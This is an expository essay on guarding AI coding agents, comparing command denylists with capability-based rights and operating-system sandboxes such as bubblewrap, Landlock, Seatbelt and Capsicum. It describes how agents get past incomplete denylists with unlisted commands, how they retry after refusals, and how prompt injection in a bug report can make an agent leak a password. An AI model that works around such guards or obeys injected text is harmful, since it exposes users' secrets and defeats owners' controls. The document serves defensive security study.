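The incomplete lists each needed between 200 and 222 more commands to block reading, so none was close to complete. Changing permissions is a much smaller problem, and an author could probably fix most lists in a few minutes. To fully block every operation that a list already partly blocks, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. That average is lower than the one for reading because many lists don't block reading at all.

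A few lists do block reading fully. They probably use a broad rule that refuses any command containing the protected file's name, since nobody is likely to have typed in more than 200 entries. Such a rule meets the study's definition but may still fail in practice, because the shell can supply a file name after the guard has checked the command's text.

Even a careful author can easily miss some commands when there are many to list. Suppose there are 217 ways to read a file and each has a 99% chance of getting onto the list, independently of the others. The chance that the list covers all of them is 0.99²¹⁷, or about 11%, and on average it will lack about two. If each has a 99.9% chance, the list is complete about 80% of the time. For a 95% chance of a complete list, each command needs about a 99.98% chance of being included. Deletion has fewer commands to cover. With 54 of them and a 99%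 chance for each, the list is complete about 58% of the time.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. An author who knows one utility for displaying text probably knows several, and one who works from a catalogue will tend to catch or miss whole groups of commands. If omissions cluster like this, the same average accuracy gives a better chance of a complete list, so 11% may be too low. An author could also run ShellSieve and add everything it finds. This would be much better than working from memory, but the list would still lack any commands that ShellSieve missed or that the next software update added.

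Longer lists also block more legitimate work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a project that used rules on commands to keep a coding agent away from part of a research code. The harness refused 64 tool calls over seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line because one command broke a rule. In one common case, the line began with a forbidden deletion, so the harness also refused the commands to configure and compile the program. Only five of the 64 refusals came from deliberate attempts to test a boundary.

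This is one project's experience, but many of the programs that can read a file are everyday tools, so blocking them outright will constantly interrupt the agent. Another 200 entries could cause less trouble if each applied only to a particular file, but the author would then have to get 200 more patterns right.

### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible explanations for the omissions.

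The first explanation is that the people who write these lists don't know about the less common commands. Chen and Lin measured how well known each command is by its rank in the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of the software on volunteers' machines. For each operation, they fitted a curve relating a command's rank to the probability that it is a bypass. Less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses, and the effect was especially strong for reading, writing and creating files.

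Chen and Lin contradict themselves about deletion, writing first that popularity made essentially no difference and then that the probability rose for all seven operations. They give only the lowest p-value, which doesn't settle the question. It is safer to treat the explanation as supported for the other operations and undecided for deletion.

The measure of popularity is also rough, because the Debian survey counts packages, and one package can contain dozens of commands, some well known and some obscure. An author may also know a command well but leave it out because the agent seems unlikely to use it, which would produce the same pattern in the data.

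The second explanation is that people who write the lists deliberately leave out commands with many uses. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that can perform more than one of the seven operations with 109 that can perform only one. The median multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, and the median single-purpose command got past 281. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the groups overlap a lot. If you picked one command from each group at random, the multi-purpose one would get past more lists about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

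This result has a simpler cause than the explanation Chen and Lin take it to support. A command that can both read and delete files can bypass lists that block either action, while one that can only read files can't bypass a list that blocks only deletion. Multi-purpose commands would therefore get past more lists even if list writers chose their entries at random. This test can't show that list writers leave these commands out on purpose, though they may well do so, and it would often be sensible.

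The third explanation is that the commands' relevant functions are hidden, so the people who write the lists don't connect them with the operation. Chen and Lin tested this with the TLDR pages, short summaries by volunteers of the most common ways to use each command. If hidden functions were the main cause, bypasses should be more common among commands whose summaries don't mention the operation. But only 5.7% of those commands were bypasses, compared with 40.1% of the commands whose summaries do mention it. For reading alone, the figures were 15.3% and 45.0%. Chen and Lin reject the explanation and conclude that the missed commands are openly documented.

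The comparison is somewhat biased against the rejected explanation. The second group contains every command whose summary doesn't mention the operation, including all the commands that can't perform it, and these pull the second figure down because they can never be bypasses. A better test would include only commands that can perform the operation and compare how often the lists omit the well-documented ones and the poorly documented ones. Still, the results show that an ordinary commercial model could find many of the missed commands from their documentation.

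The second test covers 144 commands in total, but according to the repair counts, a list needs 217 additions on average to block reading alone. Both figures can be correct if the repair counts include some programs more than once with different arguments, or if the tests used different sets of commands. Until that is clear, the repair counts are better treated as a rough guide to the amount of work than as an exact number of programs. The share of lists with gaps doesn't depend on these counts, because a single bypass makes a list incomplete.

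### What the authors of the lists wanted

Chen and Lin inferred what each list's author wanted to prevent from what the list already blocks, without interviewing the author. They give two reasons for thinking this is good enough. First, an author who wants to prevent an operation will usually block at least one obvious command for it. Second, authors tend to keep their lists short because unnecessary rules get in the way, so a rule probably reflects something the author cares about.

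This seems right for a list that names six ways of displaying an environment file, but it is less convincing for other lists. An author might block a download program to keep the agent off the internet, but if the program can also save a file, the study may count the list as blocking file creation too. The list would then appear to have dozens of gaps in a protection the author never intended. An author who blocks `rm` may only want to stop the agent from deleting things by habit, and may not care that a determined attacker could delete a file some other way.

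The definition treats a list that lacks one command the same as a list that lacks 200. That is reasonable if an attacker is choosing the command, because the attacker needs only one. If the danger is an honest mistake, the agent's likelihood of using the missing command matters too. The missing commands tend to be less popular, so a short list may prevent a good share of accidents even if it gives little protection against an attack. The study didn't measure this.

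A study could avoid guessing what the developer wants by starting from a statement of it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) starts from security rules that developers had already written for Claude Code in plain language, and checks whether any of the product's existing controls can apply each rule. Combining this approach with ShellSieve's would show how often a list fails to do what its author said it should, but nobody seems to have done so.

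Chen and Lin describe their results as lower bounds. The model can suggest only some of the bypasses that exist, and each one that ShellSieve reports has passed a test in the sandbox, so a better search could only find more. This is a good argument about the number of bypasses, but it doesn't apply to the share of lists that don't do what their authors wanted, because that share depends on a guess about what they wanted and could be too high.

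### From a gap to a harmful action

A bypass means only that the denylist will not stop a command. *One Goal, Many Commands* covers denylists for three agents, and each agent handles an unlisted command differently.

According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a command that gets past Claude Code's deny rules still triggers a permission prompt, unless an allow rule covers it or the user has turned prompts off. This is a weak second barrier because people approve prompts so readily. In Codex, the sandbox may prevent the command's effect even if the rules don't.

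OpenCode offers less protection. Its default rules are permissive, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found neither isolation by the operating system nor a classifier that rates the risk of a command. A command that gets past the denylist may therefore run. OpenCode's code also contains a newer permission engine that denies by default, which would make a gap in the denylist less serious. The three agents have similarly high rates of incomplete lists, but on these default settings a gap in an OpenCode list is the most likely to lead directly to harm.

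The study also leaves out network operations, because testing them would have required simulated servers and much more monitoring. In the test-repair example, the results apply to a command that reads the password but not to one that sends it to an attacker. Many lists forbid download programs, but the study does not show how complete those rules are. Because the study requires each command to work alone, it also excludes gaps that an agent can exploit by combining several permitted commands in one line.

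No one appears to have repeated the measurement on a new sample of lists. The closest later work, *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), compared the decisions of eight agents' own command checkers with the effects of running the same commands. All eight checkers permitted some forbidden effects. Li wrote the policies for these tests, so the results concern the checkers and not the lists that users write. But they suggest that writing the lists more carefully would not solve the whole problem.

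There is also little evidence on how well other defences would stop the bypasses that Chen and Lin found. According to Rashidi, none of the papers in the survey that propose isolation or access control for agents tested their defence against these bypasses. Rashidi suggests using ShellSieve's collection of bypasses as a test set, which would let researchers compare those defences with denylists on the same attacks.

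## What removing a capability means and why it is stronger

Each denylist that Chen and Lin found incomplete for file reading omitted at least 200 commands that can read files. An owner who removes the agent's right to read a particular file doesn't need to know any of those commands, because every program has to open the file through the operating system, which denies access.

### A name and a right in one

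Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability machines. They were designing a system for computers that run many people's programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory or an input device, and specifies what the computation may do with it. For example, a capability might let the computation only read a block of memory, or both read and write it.

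A program refers to an object by the position of its entry in the list. If the program tries to use entry 7 of a six-entry list, or to write through a read-only entry, the system suspends it and notifies the program that set it up. The system maintains the list, so a program can't give itself a new entry by writing one.

A capability names an object and carries the right to use it, whereas a file path only names the object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use "no designation without authority" to mean that a program can't even refer to an object it has no right to use. In their view, open files on Unix fall just short of being capabilities, mainly because ordinary file permissions control the channels programs use to pass open files to each other.

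### How a program comes to hold a capability

The object-capability model describes most capability systems that people have built. In this model, programs and resources are both "objects". Objects hold references to one another and can act on one another only by sending messages along those references. An object can get a reference in four ways.

The *initial conditions* are the references that exist when the system starts. In the test-repair example, the harness might start with references to the project folder, the password file and the network. *Parenthood* means that a program that creates an object receives the only reference to it. If the harness creates a process to run the tests, no other program can reach that process at first. *Endowment* means that the creator can give the new object some of its own references, so the harness can give the test process the project folder and nothing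 else. *Introduction* means that a program with references to two objects can send one of them a reference to the other. If a test needs a file of sample data, the harness can send the test process a reference to that file.

Looking up an object by its name is not one of the four ways. For the test process to obtain the password file, a program that already holds a reference to the file and can reach the test process would have to pass that reference on. The owner can therefore trace the references to find out which programs might ever obtain the file. If no chain of references connects the test process to the password file, no sequence of messages can create one.

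### Passing on less, and taking it back

A program can also pass on a weaker right than it holds, which is called attenuation. For example, the harness can read and write the project folder, but it can give a process that only reviews code just the right to read it. For finer limits, the harness can put a small program between the agent and a resource. If the agent needs to know how many customers the production database contains, the harness can create a program that holds the database connection and answers only that question, then give the agent a reference to this program instead of the connection. The protection then depends on the program's code, but the program is small enough to test and analyse.

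Revocation works in a similar way. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can end later. She creates two linked objects, gives Bob the first and keeps the second. Bob's messages pass through both objects to Carol. To end the access, Alice makes the second object drop its reference to Carol. Bob and anyone he passed his capability to still hold it, but they can no longer use it to reach Carol. This would suit an agent that needs to comment on one web page, since the harness could end the access as soon as the agent posted the comment. Revocation can't undo what the agent did before then or make it forget what it read.

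### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a company lost its billing records although every program involved did what its programmers intended. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says he changed only inessential details. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records in a file called BILL.

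A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file for writing because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that the compiler could have made. It could have refused names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some users might have had legitimate access to it. It could have used a denylist to refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived.

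The compiler had the user's rights because the user had started it, and the right to write in SYSX because Tymshare had granted it. When it tried to open a file, it could not specify which right to use. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed rights from more than two sources, and things other than files also needed protection.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to supply. Lecture slides from UT Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version. A separate launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which never receives the file's name.

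### Why an agent is in the same position

An agent that runs under its user's account has all the user's rights, and it acts on text from other people. Suppose someone posts a bug report that asks for the contents of a settings file that holds the production password. The poster has no right to open the file, but the agent does. If the agent follows the request, the operating system checks the user's account and opens the file, much as Tymshare's system opened BILL. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call agents built on language models "confused deputies by construction" for this reason.

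An agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's code wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer could have attached the right capability to each. A language model receives the programmer's request and the bug report as one stream of text, with no reliable record of whose authority each part carries. Miller and colleagues point out that even when a deputy's rights are distinct, it can misuse them unless it keeps track of what each one is for, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will do this.

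Capabilities therefore protect an agent less than they would have protected the compiler, and the benefit comes mainly from withholding rights. An agent that has the right to read the password and the right to use the network may follow instructions in a bug report to use both, but those instructions can't give it a right it lacks.

### Two conditions for safety

The difference between a denylist and a limited set of rights is easier to see in a formal statement. Let *H* be the set of all actions that would cause a forbidden effect on a particular machine, and let *D* be the set of actions that a denylist refuses. The denylist is safe only if *D* contains every member of *H*:

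*H* ⊆ *D*

Even this may not be enough, because several actions that are harmless alone can cause a forbidden effect together.

Now let *K* be the set of rights that the agent's processes hold, *s*₀ the state of the machine when the agent starts, and *F* the set of forbidden states, such as those in which the password has left the machine. The state includes who holds which rights, because some operations pass rights on. *K* is safe if no sequence of operations permitted by *K* leads from *s*₀ to a state in *F*:

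Reach(*K*, *s*₀) ∩ *F* = ∅

Reach(*K*, *s*₀) stands for all the states that such sequences can lead to, including *s*₀ itself.

The second condition has no term for the model. The model can only choose the next operation, and an operation takes effect only if *K* permits it. The machine starts in a state within Reach(*K*, *s*₀), and every permitted operation leads to another state within it, so no run can leave it. If *K* is safe, it is safe for every choice the model could make. This holds even if the model misunderstands the task, follows injected instructions or is an untested new version, or if an attacker takes its place and types the commands.

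The second condition leaves out the model, but that isn't its only advantage, since a denylist containing every harmful action would also stop those actions whatever the model chose. The conditions also differ in what the owner has to know to check them. For a denylist, the owner has to know *H*, which depends on every program on the machine, every option of those programs and every script they might run. *H* also grows when someone installs software. To check *K*, the owner starts with a short list of rights and works out what they allow. New software running with the same rights doesn't add to them, although it may make an effect easier to produce.

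A set of rights also provides fail-safe defaults. Removing a right from *K* can only take operations away, so a safe set stays safe if the owner makes it smaller.

The condition protects only against the effects that the owner has included in *F*, and in the test-repair example *F* doesn't include the loss of the project's own files.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the agent can't create rights for itself. Dennis and Van Horn's system ensured this by keeping the lists where programs couldn't write to them. Some later systems, such as Amoeba, used long secret numbers as capabilities, so any program that learned a number had the right that went with it. An access token for a web service works the same way. If the agent can read a file containing a token, it has the token's rights, even if no one meant to grant them.

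Iyer and Babu's method withholds a high-risk tool, such as one that sends email, until the task needs it and the system has recorded a fact that authorises its use, such as "recipient confirmed". An ordinary filter judges a call after the model attempts it, but a model without the tool can't make the call. In tests on their own benchmark with seven commercially hosted models, the method eliminated high-risk calls caused by injected instructions, and the agents still completed tasks that properly required those tools. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorising fact.

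The design makes the first result almost certain, since a model can't call a tool that the system won't run. The collapse is more informative because it shows how much depends on where the authorising fact comes from. In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, the recipient becomes confirmed when the agent reads an email. They specify that the confirmation must come from verified details of the message, not its text. But verified details can show only who sent a message, and the user may not want to write back to that person. A system can therefore record a fact correctly and still treat it as permission for something the user never agreed to.

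The system must also check every route to an effect. If *K* gives no right to use the network but some tool can send data without a check, the agent can perform more operations than the owner analysed. Iyer and Babu assume that the software serving the model will refuse any call to a hidden tool, even if the model knows the tool's name or sends a malformed request. Otherwise, hiding the tool would only make the model less likely to use it.

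The owner also has to count what the agent can do through other programs. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish a program's permissions, which are the rights it holds directly, from its authority, which includes the effects it can cause through others. Suppose one process can read every file and write in the project folder, but can't use the network. Another can use the network and read the project folder, but can't open the password file. Neither can leak the password alone, but the first can copy it into the project folder and the second can send it from there.

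The other program may even belong to the programmer. An agent limited to the project folder can write a test that reads the password file. The test will fail when the agent runs it, but if the programmer later runs it from an ordinary terminal, it has the programmer's rights and can read the file. The password file was therefore within the agent's authority, even though the agent never had permission to read it.

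Authority is harder to work out than permission because it depends on how other programs behave and what they may do later. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both for a small programming language, with separate limits for what a program can do now and what it could eventually do. The safety condition requires the eventual limit. An owner who can't analyse another program should assume that it will do anything the agent asks that the program's own rights allow.

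### Why repeated attempts matter

Repeated attempts make it more likely that something gets past a guard with gaps, just as they do with a model's own refusals. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of finding a gap, 100 attempts find at least one about 87% of the time, and 35 attempts are enough to make finding one more likely than not. To keep the total chance below 5% over 100 attempts, each attempt's chance would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

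An agent can make 100 attempts without intending to get around the guard. When the guard refuses a command, the harness usually returns the refusal to the model as an error, and the model looks for another way to do the job. This helps when a command fails because of a typo, but it also makes the agent search for gaps in the guard. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a long-running model that acted against its instructions.

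The 2% figure is only an illustration. Dependence between attempts can help an attacker who searches methodically, but it can also make the guard harder to get past. A guard with fixed rules gives the same answer whenever it receives the same command, so repetition alone achieves nothing. Some guards may have no gap that the agent would ever find. If half of all guards were like this and the other half had a 4% chance of failing at each attempt, the average chance of failure on the first attempt would still be 2%, but the chance of a failure within 100 attempts would be about 49%.

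If the agent lacks the right to perform an action and the three assumptions hold, its chance of success is zero no matter how many times it tries. The owner may have made a mistake in the analysis, or the mechanism may have a flaw, and repeated attempts could find either. But once the owner fixes the mistake, every wording that depended on it fails, whereas adding a missing command to a denylist leaves the other missing commands unblocked.

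### When nobody can tell whether a right will leak

The safety condition covers every sequence of permitted operations, and there may be infinitely many. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can check such a condition for every access-control system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" represents a system as a table of rights, like the one a reference monitor checks, and a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command can test whether certain rights are present and, if they are, add or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

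The proof shows how to make such a table behave like a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and ownership links each square to the next. The rights a row holds over itself record the symbol on that square and, for the current square, the state of the machine. Each command carries out one step of the machine, adding a new row when the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every access-control system whether a right will leak.

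Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that works for every case, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues make the same point and add that people who verify operating systems have to work with restricted or individual cases.

If commands can't create new users, programs or objects, an algorithm can always decide the question, but it would probably take exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm can also always decide it if each command makes only one change to the table, but Harrison and colleagues consider such systems too limited to be realistic.

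Another restricted model, the take-grant model, gives a much better result. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in the same year, and that an algorithm can decide the security of such a system in time proportional to the system's size. The model represents rights as arrows between programs and objects. A program with a "take" right over another can copy the rights the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right can give the other its own rights. Rights can spread only along chains of these connections, so an algorithm can look for a chain. This works even if programs can create any number of new objects.

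The owner of an agent can often choose an even simpler system, in which the harness gives the agent's processes a few rights at the start and no operation lets them gain more rights to anything outside. The owner can then see which rights the processes hold by reading a list that won't grow while the agent runs. The owner still needs to analyze what the processes can do through other programs.

Harrison and colleagues recommend leaving trusted users out of the table before testing for leaks, because an owner can always grant rights to others and the test would otherwise classify every system as unsafe. A programmer who carefully approves an agent's requests would count as trusted, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment were not that careful. If an approval can widen the agent's rights, the owner should include in *K* any rights that an approval could add.

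### Objections to capability systems

Miller and colleagues answer three common objections to capability systems. The first is that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, in which each object has a list of the users who may use it. Both seem to store the same table of rights, one by rows and the other by columns. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows the rights at one moment but not how they can change. An access list must also name each user or program, and it is difficult to keep current when programs constantly start and stop. In practice, systems that use access lists give rights to user accounts instead of individual programs.

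In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk also reject the equivalence of access control and capabilities. They model both kinds of system in a programming language and prove that the two are fundamentally different.

The second objection is that capabilities spread too easily. In 1984, W. E. Boebert described a system with a secret level and an ordinary level, in which programs at the secret level could read ordinary memory but not write to it. A program at the ordinary level could store its own write capability in that memory, where a secret-level program could pick it up and use it to write secrets into ordinary memory. Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the system Boebert described, but answer that it depends on treating capabilities as ordinary data, and that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities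 separate from data. If a program can read data from a block of memory but can't take capabilities from it, the attack fails.

Critics also object that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true, but Alice can still end the access with her two linked objects.

Peter Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, criticised *Capability Myths Demolished* on a cryptography mailing list. He argued that anyone can demolish a myth by choosing the examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. Miller and colleagues do cite working systems, including KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities. Hardy reports that the capability systems he worked on performed very well and were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, but he worked for the company behind KeyKOS. The examples show that such systems can work, but they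 are much weaker evidence of how well people can manage them in ordinary use.

This matters less for agents because the safety condition applies to any mechanism that limits what the agent's processes can do and meets the three assumptions. Such mechanisms include the sandboxes of ordinary operating systems as well as pure capability systems.

### How much comes from default deny

Some of the advantage comes from checking objects instead of command text, and some comes from default deny, but an owner can use either without the other.

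Checking objects makes the result independent of the model's choices. Even a list of forbidden folders has this advantage for the folders on it, if the operating system enforces the list. A command allowlist lacks this advantage, even though it denies unlisted commands by default.

Default deny protects objects that the owner forgot or couldn't have known about. If someone makes a copy of the password next month, the agent can't read it unless it is saved somewhere the agent can already read. An owner needs both object checks and default deny to satisfy the safety condition for a secret with unknown copies.

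Tymshare's operating system checked the file itself when the compiler tried to open it, and opened only files that its rules allowed. These two protections did not save the billing records, because the compiler had a right to write to the billing file, BILL, and used it for the wrong purpose. Capabilities provide both protections and also join the name of an object to the right to use it, which would have prevented this misuse. This third protection matters more for a service that holds the rights of several people and accepts requests from all of them than for an agent whose processes all share one small set of rights.

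## Limits set by the operating system

Linux, macOS and Windows can all run a program with fewer rights than the user's account has, and the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex rely on this. A programmer can therefore take rights away from an agent without switching to a capability operating system such as KeyKOS.

A program can calculate and use its own memory without help. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel tracks the limits on each process (a running program), and a process passes its limits to any process it starts. If the harness starts `npm test` with reduced rights, everything `npm` starts has reduced rights too.

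### How Linux limits a process

A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the machine. In a mount namespace, the process has its own arrangement of folders, and a folder that the sandbox leaves out has no path there. If the process tries to open a password file in that folder, it gets the same error as if the file didn't exist. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, so a process in it can't reach any server.

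On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces and then starts a command inside them. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) gives the core of Codex's command line as `bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`. The first option makes the whole disk read-only inside the sandbox, and the second makes the project folder writable. A command run this way can see files outside the project but can't change them.

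Landlock is designed to restrict ambient rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026), and a process can use it to restrict itself without an administrator's help. The process first declares which kinds of action Landlock should control, such as writing to files or making network connections. Landlock then denies every action of those kinds unless a rule allows it. In Salaün's example, one rule allows programs under `/usr` to be read and run, and others allow the look-ups that turn a server's name into an address. Writing to any file fails because no rule allows it. Once the process applies the rules, they bind it and every process it starts later. None of these processes can remove the rules, but they can add further sets, and an action must then satisfy every set.

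The default-deny rule covers only the kinds of action that the process declares, and older kernels don't support them all. Salaün recommends that a program check what the kernel supports and skip the rest, so that users get as much protection as their machine can give. This makes sense for adding some protection against a program's own bugs, but it means the same sandbox could restrict the network on one laptop and leave it open on an older one. An agent's owner would usually be better off if the sandbox refused to start on the older laptop.

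Landlock's network rules can restrict which ports a program uses, but not which servers it contacts. Almost all encrypted web traffic uses port 443, so a rule that lets a command download packages through that port also lets it contact an attacker's server. A sandbox needs another mechanism to allow only the package server.

Seccomp filters system calls. For each call, the kernel runs a small filter program that examines the call's number and arguments. The filter can let the call proceed, return an error or end the process. But when a program opens a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the file's path and can't read the text stored there. The filter can therefore stop a process from opening any files, but it can't allow `README.md` and refuse the password file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering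 "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, which helps because a flaw in a rarely used system call could let a process escape its other limits.

The operating system must also stop a restricted process from borrowing the rights of a less restricted one. Landlock lets one process take control of another through the debugging interface only if the first has all the rights of the second. Some programs run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. Landlock and seccomp normally require a setting that prevents a process from gaining rights this way. Salaün warns that without this setting, such programs could become confused deputies, like Tymshare's compiler.

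### macOS, Windows and Capsicum

On macOS, the program `sandbox-exec` runs a command under a profile, and a part of the system called Seatbelt enforces the profile. Codex writes the profile when it runs a command. The simplified version in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* first denies everything, then allows all reading, and allows writing only in listed folders.

Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, reports in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no ready-made sandbox suitable for a coding agent. AppContainer, Windows's own capability-based sandbox, suits an app whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs it decides to use.

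OpenAI therefore created a new security identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder. Commands run under a restricted token, which makes Windows make two checks on each attempt to write. The account running the command must have write access, and so must at least one identity on a short list that includes the new identity and "Everyone". As a result, commands can still write to folders that are writable by everyone.

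*Capsicum: practical capabilities for UNIX* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) presents Capsicum, which is part of the FreeBSD operating system. After a process enters Capsicum's "capability mode", it can't use global names, such as file paths or process IDs, and can use only the open files and connections it already holds or that another process passes to it. Each of these can carry a list of permitted operations, such as reading without writing. A process that holds an open folder can open files inside it but can't reach the rest of the disk. Child processes start in the same mode, and neither they nor their parent can leave it.

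| Mechanism | What it limits | Is it a capability in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files and networks a process can refer to | Only partly. Objects left out of view have no name, but a process can use the others by naming them. |
| Landlock | Actions on folders and network ports | No. The process names an object, and the kernel checks the process's rules. |
| Seccomp | Which system calls a process can make | No. A filter can't tell one file path from another. |
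| Seatbelt | Actions listed in a profile | No. It checks named objects, as Landlock does. |
| Windows restricted token | Which files a process can change | No. Windows checks a list of identities attached to the file. |
| Capsicum | All use of global names | Yes. The process must hold the object it uses. |

In Linux, "capabilities" also means the separate privileges that make up the administrator's power. These differ from capabilities in the sense used here because they don't refer to particular objects.

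Capsicum is the closest to the theory and the hardest to use with a coding agent. Watson and colleagues adapted existing programs to run in capability mode, including the compression program `gzip`. An agent's shell, compilers and test runners would also need adapting, because they constantly open files by name. The other mechanisms work with unmodified programs, which is probably why agents use them.

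### Checking at the moment of use

Some earlier sandboxes used wrappers, an extra layer of code that examined each system call before the kernel carried it out. Tal Garfinkel described problems with this approach in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003). A wrapper might read the path `notes.txt` from a program's memory and approve it, after which the kernel reads the path again to open the file. If another part of the program changes the text between the two readings, the kernel opens a file that the wrapper never checked. A symbolic link, which is a name that leads to another file, causes a similar problem because someone can change where it leads after the check without changing the path.

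In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Robert Watson bypassed several real wrapper systems by changing a system call's arguments after the wrapper checked them but before the kernel used them. A wrapper could therefore fail even if its rules were correct.

Seccomp filters can't follow addresses into memory because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, a program could change what is stored there after the filter has checked it. A filter can check only the values passed directly in the system call. Landlock and Seatbelt can enforce rules about particular files because they check inside the kernel, after it has worked out which file a path leads to.

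Seccomp can also hand a system call to a supervising program. According to the documentation, the supervisor should copy the path into its own memory, where the process can't change it, before deciding whether to allow the call. The supervisor can then open the file itself and pass the open file to the process, which is close to giving the process a capability.

A guard that approves commands has the same weakness as a wrapper, but with a longer delay between the check and the action. The test runner may open its first file several seconds after the guard approves `npm test`.

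Current sandboxes still make some checks too early. When the network proxy is on, Codex looks up a server's name and blocks the connection if the address belongs to the local machine or a private network. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check because a later look-up of the same name could return a different address. The gap would close completely only if the connection had to use the address Codex checked.

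File rules can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that on Linux, Codex may turn a rule against reading any `.env` file into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts. The list would presumably not include files that a command creates later, or files in folders too deep for the search to reach. A rule that covers a whole folder avoids this problem.

### What the two sandboxes restrict by default

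The table compares the default settings on a programmer's own machine, using Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from May and July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Systems | macOS, Linux, and Linux inside Windows | macOS, Linux and Windows |
| Writing | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Project folder and temporary folders |
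| Reading | Almost the whole machine | Almost the whole machine |
| Network | No servers approved at first; the user or a classifier can approve more | Off |

Both sandboxes cover the agent's commands and their child processes, but not MCP servers. Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on with `/sandbox`. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows itself, so Windows users who want one have to work inside the Linux system that Windows can host.

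The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't work. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. Codex's newer permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026, are safer here because, according to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen profile.

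Sandboxes also let an agent work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Much of this reduction is expected, because Claude Code's "auto-allow" mode runs most sandboxed commands without asking.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts, not security. Turning off every prompt without a sandbox would reduce them by 100% without improving security. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how carefully its staff read the remaining prompts. Fewer prompts might improve security indirectly, because testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused the dangerous command less often as the prompts added up. An 84% reduction would cut a session's prompts from 50 to eight, and people might read those eight more carefully. Anthropic would need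 to test this separately.

### Why a list of forbidden paths is still a list

A test script can read the production password under the default settings of either product. Anthropic warns that its defaults leave files with login details readable and that Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block, so the owner has to name them.

One entry for the password file in the operating system's deny list stops every program from opening it. But the owner is still listing what to forbid and allowing everything else, so programs can still read a backup the owner forgot or a log file that happens to contain the password.

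The owner can reverse the default. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives settings for Claude Code that block the user's whole home folder and then reopen only the project. A copy of the password on an external drive would still be readable, but a newer setting blocks such drives too. Codex's permission profiles can go further. They can deny reads across the whole disk and then grant access to the project and a minimal set of system files that common tools need. A password file outside the project is then unreadable unless it is one of those system files. However, many projects keep passwords in an environment file inside the project folder, and that file needs its own rule.

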